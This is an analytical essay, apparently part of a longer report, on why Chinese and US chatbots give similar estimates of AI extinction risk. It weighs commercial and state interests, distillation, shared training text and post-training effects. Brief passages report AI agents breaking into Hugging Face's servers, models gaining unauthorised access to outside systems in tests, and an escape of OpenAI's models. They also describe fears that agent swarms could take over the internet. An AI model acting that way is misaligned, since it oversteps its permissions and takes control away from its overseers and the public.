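In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that the *Global Times* called a "Cold War playbook", Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

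Warnings like this can be good for business, because people will assume that a model that might take over the internet is powerful. A lab's caution also looks more valuable when the danger is greater. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race. A leading company that persuades everyone to slow down may keep its lead, and Amodei wrote that developers could pace their work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Axios reported that some people suspected "fear marketing" when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

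That suspicion doesn't explain why OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan, since a slowdown that protected Anthropic's lead would have hurt their companies. Perhaps all three men expected rules that would keep out newcomers. But Axios also notes that influential AI figures had expressed similar fears for years before Anthropic had shares to sell.

Companies also need to reassure people, since few customers want a product they think is likely to be deadly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. He also said that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. A company can combine alarm with reassurance by arguing that AI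 in general is dangerous, so it matters that careful people build it.

The papers for Anthropic's share offering contain both messages. On the first page of its *Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' profits against the long-term benefit of humanity, so on paper its interests include more than money. Nolan quotes the company's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company disclosed over 90 pages of risk factors, including that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests.

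Securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong, and Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) gives this as the reason for the warning, which looks like the most alarming statement any AI company has made. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, argues that the filing plays the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, as if Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company. Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares in November, and the price ended the first day 17% higher, so the warning evidently didn't scare them off. Whether it attracted them is unknown, because there was no sale of the same shares without the warning to compare.

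Companies in different countries can share commercial interests. Two days before Xu recommended speeding up, Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip company Nvidia, said that AI safety needed no new laws and that safety and speed did not conflict. Xu's and Huang's companies both sell the hardware that faster development requires. IT之家 also quotes Huang as saying that nobody in China talks about AI doom, but the warnings from Zeng Yi and Xue Lan contradict this.

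### The predictions and the results

The table lists predictions based on these interests. Where an interest favours opposite answers, each answer has its own row. The results come from Kauk's survey and Opper's polls, which were all in English.

| Whose interest | What a chatbot serving it would do | What the models did | Does the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state, looking in control | Give a lower chance of extinction than US models | Chinese models gave similar or slightly higher figures | No |
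| Chinese state, seeking credit | Call loss of control a serious danger and recommend joint governance | Most named loss of control, but almost none used official language | Only the first half, which also holds for US models |
| Chinese developers, protecting sales | Give a lower chance of extinction than US models | Similar or slightly higher figures | No |
| Developers of open models | Give a lower chance of extinction than closed models | No detectable difference | No |
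| Developers of open models | Avoid blaming misuse | Almost no model of any kind chose misuse | Yes, but it holds for closed models too |
| White House | Call extinction very unlikely | The typical model in the survey said about 10% | No |
| US labs, selling power and caution | Give a higher chance of extinction than Chinese models | Similar or slightly lower figures | No |
| US labs, calming customers | Give a lower chance of extinction than Chinese models | Similar or slightly lower figures | Perhaps |
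| US labs, continuing to build | Take the danger seriously but reject a pause | All six models in one poll rejected a pause | Yes, but one of the six was Chinese |

In the English data, the American models are, if anything, more reassuring about extinction than the Chinese models, most clearly in the upper bounds that Kauk collected. These data give no support to the simplest prediction, that Chinese models play down extinction.

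It would be hasty to suspect the White House or the American labs because American models gave the lower figures. Many readers would have blamed censorship if Chinese models had given them, and that would have been just as hasty. Half of the models came out months before the September accord, so it can't have shaped them. The difference in best estimates might also come from Kauk's adjustment for price.

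More expensive models give higher estimates of extinction risk. A company might train its best product to answer this way to make it seem frighteningly powerful. But expensive models may also have more information about the arguments for extinction risk, or reason about them better.

The two predictions that hold without qualification in one country also hold in the other, so they are little use for detecting anyone's influence. For example, open-weight developers have a clear reason to avoid the subject of misuse. Makers of closed models could use the subject to attack open ones, but they evidently didn't train their models to bring it up either.

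### How an interest could leave no trace

An interest can affect the answers even when the prediction based on it fails. The most serious problem is that Kauk's comparison can detect only differences between groups. Suppose that models would answer 15% without interference, and that Chinese and American developers both trained them down to 10% to keep customers calm. The two groups would give the same figure, so the comparison would show no influence, though every answer had dropped by five percentage points. To find such an effect, researchers would have to compare each model before and after post-training.

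Opposing interests can also cancel out within a company. If its safety staff raise a model's estimate by three points and its product team lowers it by three, the estimate doesn't change. Anthropic's filing shows how the same company can have lawyers who want to disclose every danger and managers who want to sound normal.

A government's or company's interests may affect parts of a chatbot's answer other than the probability it gives for catastrophe. Beijing cares about who governs AI and whom people blame for the danger, and a chatbot could answer 10% alongside almost any view on those questions. Kauk's list of causes also had no separate entry for a few companies controlling the most powerful AI, which was the DeepSeek developer's main fear, so a Chinese model that would have given this answer had to choose another cause.

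A company can also have an interest in how its chatbot answers without acting on it. Changing how a model answers takes work, and Chinese regulators don't require developers to test answers about AI risk. Developers everywhere also want accurate models, and a chatbot that gave an absurdly low figure might lose the trust of the customers its maker wanted to calm. A company might also change the answers in its Chinese app, which Kauk didn't test.

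Questions on which two parties want opposite answers would allow better predictions. *Corporate Loyalty* found that models tend to play down their own makers' controversies, so a company's influence may be easier to see when the question concerns its own conduct. For example, researchers could ask whether publishing a model's weights makes a catastrophe more likely. DeepSeek would want its model to say no, while a company that keeps its weights closed would prefer a yes.

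Chinese and American models might disagree about openness because their training texts do, or because the Chinese government favours open-source AI. Some American companies also publish their models' weights, so comparing American models could help separate these explanations from the companies' own interests. If American open models defended openness as firmly as Chinese ones, and American closed models didn't, the companies' interests would be the likelier cause. If only the Chinese models defended it, the government's position or Chinese training text would be likelier.

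## Why do Chinese and US models answer so much alike?

In English, Chinese and American models give similar chances of human extinction and similar reasons for them. The best-supported explanation is that the models learned about AI risk from much the same writing. Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the outputs of American ones, or used similar post-training methods. Or perhaps the question leads almost any model to a round number. More than one of these explanations could be true.

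### Shared text and published estimates

The similarity extends beyond AI risk to moral questions. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* tested ten Chinese and ten American models on two surveys, one of 36 statements about morality and one of 19 actions, from divorce to terrorism, that people rate as more or less justifiable. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Each model took each survey 20 times in each of six set-ups, which combined English or Chinese with a Chinese identity, an American identity or none.

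On the list of actions, the Chinese models leaned towards American answers about a tenth less than the American models did. On the moral statements, the two groups showed no clear difference unless the researchers gave the models an identity. Telling a model that it was Chinese reduced its lean towards American answers only slightly. Chinese law requires chatbots to uphold socialist values, yet the Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

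Chinese and US models may answer alike because both are trained on English text. The same paper cites an estimate that about half the text on the internet is in English, and developers need all the text they can get. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) provides better evidence that training text affects models' answers. Lim and Röttger asked two American and two Chinese models to write letters, reports, plots of novels and other texts about 60 political issues, using 36,000 prompts per model. Another model then labelled each text as favourable, neutral or critical. The table gives the results for the 30 issues about China.

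| Model | Favourable in English | Favourable in Chinese | Critical in English | Critical in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 11% | 31% | 33% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | 12% | 22% | 40% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 16% | 38% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 13% | 39% | 27% | 11% |

In English, DeepSeek's model criticised China about as often as OpenAI's did. In Chinese, all four models became friendlier to China. The American models probably learned this from Chinese text, as GPT-3.5 seems to have done. Across all 60 issues, changing the language altered the answers slightly more than changing the model's country of origin. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) also found that answers to factual questions followed the language of the question, while answers to disputed questions also depended on the model's training.

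Published estimates of extinction risk are part of the shared text. The models' answer of 10% looks more like a blend of several estimates than a figure repeated from the survey that Kauk took the question from, in which the researchers' median was 5%. The blend may include the survey's higher mean and Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20%.

Kauk also found that newer models agree more closely. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones. The narrowing could be due to more shared training text, including published estimates, to developers using more similar methods, or to more distillation.

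### Did Chinese models learn their views from American ones?

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, could pass on opinions along with skills. OpenAI alleged in January 2025 that DeepSeek had used its models this way. Users had also seen a DeepSeek model call itself GPT-4, though it could have learned that from ChatGPT transcripts on the web.

The later accusations were more detailed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It cited internet addresses, payment patterns and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also reported that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic competes with these companies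 and used the findings to argue for export controls, so it is not a neutral source.

On 8 September the NSA, an American intelligence agency, joined the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA in accusing six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of model distillation. According to the news site CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives newer counts from Anthropic, including over 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba from May to July and 12.1 million linked to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Moonshot at the end of September.

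China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote its argument that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports borrowing in the other direction, with prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

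Even if the accusations are correct, they don't show that Chinese models got their views on extinction from Claude or GPT. Anthropic reported that the companies mainly wanted to copy Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and using software tools. It also argued that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If a model can learn to code from Claude without learning to refuse the same requests, it might not learn Claude's opinions either.

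The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they affected DeepSeek's models. If each of DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total about 12 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the text that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. But developers use far less text in post-training, so the same exchanges could have a large effect there.

Timing is weak evidence against distillation as the main cause. The American agencies allege that distillation campaigns have run since at least late 2024, but two Chinese models from 2023, Baichuan 2 and Yi-34B, already answered more like Americans in the values surveys. The campaigns may have begun earlier, though, and the developers of those two models could have used ChatGPT's outputs before anyone complained.

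*ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance's founder barred researchers from distilling rivals' models, and that Anthropic had not accused the company of distillation. If distillation made Chinese models sound American, ByteDance's models should sound less American than Alibaba's. Comparing them would take little effort, though one company is a small sample and its researchers might have ignored the ban.

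But DeepSeek may also have used some of Claude's outputs to make its own models less like Claude. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and Party leaders, and thinks DeepSeek wanted them for training its models to avoid censored topics.

### Similar post-training

Developers in both countries train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. *Made-in China* suggests that the emphasis on harmlessness may partly explain why the models answer more like Americans than like Chinese people. This is because the models and American respondents both gave their highest ratings to statements about caring for others, while Chinese respondents gave those statements only average ratings. Similar training could also teach models to discuss extinction in the same way, neither dismissing the risk nor calling it certain. Nobody seems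 to have tested this by comparing models' answers about extinction before and after post-training.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) made that comparison for attitudes to countries. They tested seven open-weight models, each from a different developer, in a base version (pretraining only) and a chat version (with post-training too). They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted *less* justifiably, so that a tendency to pick the first option wouldn't be mistaken for bias towards a country.

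The models' preferences are given in log-odds, where 0 is neutral, a positive score favours China, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Six of the seven base models scored between −0.73 and −0.15. The seventh, GLM 4, may not have been a true base model. After post-training, the scores ranged from −2.77 to +2.91. The highest was from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which had scored −0.15 as a base model but favoured China by about 18 to 1 after post-training.

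Post-training therefore pushed these models apart. It moved all three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. The fourth, Yi, moved slightly away. With only seven models, a match or mismatch at least this strong between the direction of the shifts and the developers' countries would occur by chance about one time in eight. A test that also used the size of the shifts gave stronger evidence (P = 0.032). Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China, and its score fell to +0.84 when it had to explain its reasoning first.

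The title of Bladon and Bent's paper overstates the case against training data. Waight and colleagues made a model's answers more favorable to the Chinese government just by adding state-scripted news to its pretraining, so data can create a bias. Bladon and Bent accept that a base model may have preferences that their multiple-choice format doesn't reveal, in which case post-training might only bring them out. They tested small models, and they can't tell whether Alibaba intended the result or whether it was a side effect of other training.

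Still, their results suggest how the same models can answer alike on one subject and differently on another. Pretraining on similar text may lead them to similar answers at first. Post-training can then make their answers less alike on questions about countries and perhaps more alike on questions about harm.

### Does the question invite 10%?

A model that has to estimate the probability of human extinction might answer 10% because the number is round and sounds serious but not hysterical. Kauk's format may have made that answer more likely, since responses had to be a probability between 0 and 1, and 0.1 is easy to write.

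But some models consistently gave higher figures than others. By Kauk's reliability estimate, about 54% of the variation in single answers came from stable differences between models and their reasoning settings, and the rest came from changes between runs. More expensive models also gave higher estimates. A convention could explain why most answers were near 10%, but not why particular models were regularly above or below it.

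The format can also hide disagreement. In Opper's poll with a fixed list of probabilities, the Chinese models started higher than the American ones. Six single answers don't establish a national difference, but they show that the two groups don't choose the same number in every format. A habit of saying 10% also wouldn't explain why the models give such similar reasons.

### When a model's country matters

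A model's nationality can be a poor predictor of its answers on foreign policy. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models the text of 5,555 United Nations resolutions and told them to vote without representing any country. GPT-5 supported 97% of the resolutions, Gemini 89% and Claude Sonnet 78%. DeepSeek supported only 38%, although China had supported 85%.

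Chupilkin then placed models and countries on one scale, using a standard method from political science that gives more weight to resolutions that divide countries along geopolitical lines. On resolutions since 2001, DeepSeek came closest to France among the Security Council's five permanent members, and the three American models came closest to Russia. All four models were farthest from the United States. By a simpler count of matching votes, the American models agreed most with China, while DeepSeek agreed with China least.

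The DeepSeek model differed sharply from the American models, but its votes were no closer to China's. Its many votes against resolutions may partly reflect a general tendency to answer no. Chupilkin used one English prompt and collected one answer per resolution, which isn't enough to rule this out. The American models may have endorsed the principles in the resolutions, such as a right to food, while the US government voted on the resolutions' legal and strategic consequences.

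The other test, *Hawkish AI?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think-tank, gave DeepSeek-V3 over 400 international crises and asked what a country should do. DeepSeek recommended escalation more often than GPT-4o and Claude did. The paper describes this as a tendency it shares with Chinese models such as Qwen2, but Google's Gemini and Meta's small Llama model behaved similarly. DeepSeek showed no distinctive pattern in the other areas tested, which included alliances and intervention.

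A model's origin may matter mainly where its developer has a reason to intervene, which would reconcile these results with the strong national differences on Taiwan or Tiananmen. A Chinese company can get into trouble over an answer about Tiananmen, but probably not over one about divorce or a UN vote on food. DeepSeek's requests for censorship-safe answers fit this account. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) also supports it, finding that Chinese models for domestic users differ in their moral assessments from those for international users.

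Other evidence fits it less well. Bladon and Bent left out the most heavily censored subjects, but compared politically charged disputes, such as those over sovereignty, with more routine ones, such as trade. On average, Qwen favoured China equally in both groups, though its highest score was on sovereignty. It even preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland, which Alibaba had no reason to train it to do. Lim and Röttger similarly found that a model's origin mattered more than the language on how the United States handles natural disasters, a subject Chinese censors care little about.

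A rival explanation fits these cases better. A model's country of origin may matter whenever a question invites it to take sides for or against China or the United States, whether or not the subject is sensitive. A developer could cause this by accident, for instance by training a model on politically acceptable answers about China until it favours China in general. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, also found that models reacted to country labels in descriptions of historical events, and that swapping the labels sometimes increased their bias.

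Differences in training text can explain why American models become friendlier to China in Chinese, but not why Chinese models refuse questions that American models answer in the same language. Deliberate training better explains the refusals. The broader preference for China is more likely a side the models took without their developers intending it.

Both accounts predict similar answers to Kauk's question, which names no country and touches no censored subject. Researchers could tell the accounts apart by asking models two other questions. The first would ask whether China's or the United States' AI weather forecasts are more trustworthy. The second would ask how citizens might organise to stop their government from building superintelligence, without naming a country. Chinese and American models should differ more on the first question if side-taking is what matters, and more on the second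 if the developer's reasons are.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The four explanations for the similarity make different predictions, at least in their simplest forms.

| Experiment | Shared text | Distillation | Similar post-training | Conventional figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in Chinese and English | Both countries' models change together | Chinese models sound American in both languages | Little change in either language | Same number, perhaps different reasons |
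| Compare base and chat versions | Alike in both | Alike mainly in chat versions | Alike mainly in chat versions | Alike in both |
| Replace the number with a choice between two unfamiliar scenarios | Still alike | Still alike | Still alike | Less alike |
| Compare developers that distilled with ones that didn't | No difference | Distillers closer to US models | No difference | No difference |

The base models may be awkward to test. In English, Bladon and Bent's Mistral base model put only 0.04% of its probability on the permitted letters, so its "preference" between them meant little. Researchers could instead measure how likely each model is to continue a neutral sentence with one view of AI risk or another. Kauk proposes testing one explanation more directly by training a model without published estimates of extinction risk and seeing whether it still answers about 10%. Only a developer,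 or someone with a similar budget, could do this for a large model.

Comparing a company's app with its downloaded weights would show whether the product people use also answers like US models. Suppose Kimi's weights, run on a foreign server, answered in Chinese that the chance of catastrophe was 10%, while the official app refused to give a number. The model would still resemble its American rivals, but the refusal would come from something the company had added to the app.

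To test whether Chinese policy affects chatbots' answers, researchers could compare Chinese models trained before and after the official shift of July 2026, when Xi named loss of control. They could use American models to account for other changes. In a hypothetical example, the share of answers in Chinese that call for measures against loss of control rises from 20% to 45% in Chinese models and from 20% to 35% in American ones. The 15-point rise they share could come from world news, such as the escape of OpenAI's models that same month. Only the Chinese models' extra ten points might reflect Chinese policy, and even those could come from official text in their training data.

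To identify the right models, researchers would need to check which events each one can describe without searching the web. Release dates alone aren't enough, because a model released in September may have been trained on text that ended in the spring. Researchers should also keep copies of the older open-weight models, since companies can withdraw the versions they host at any time.
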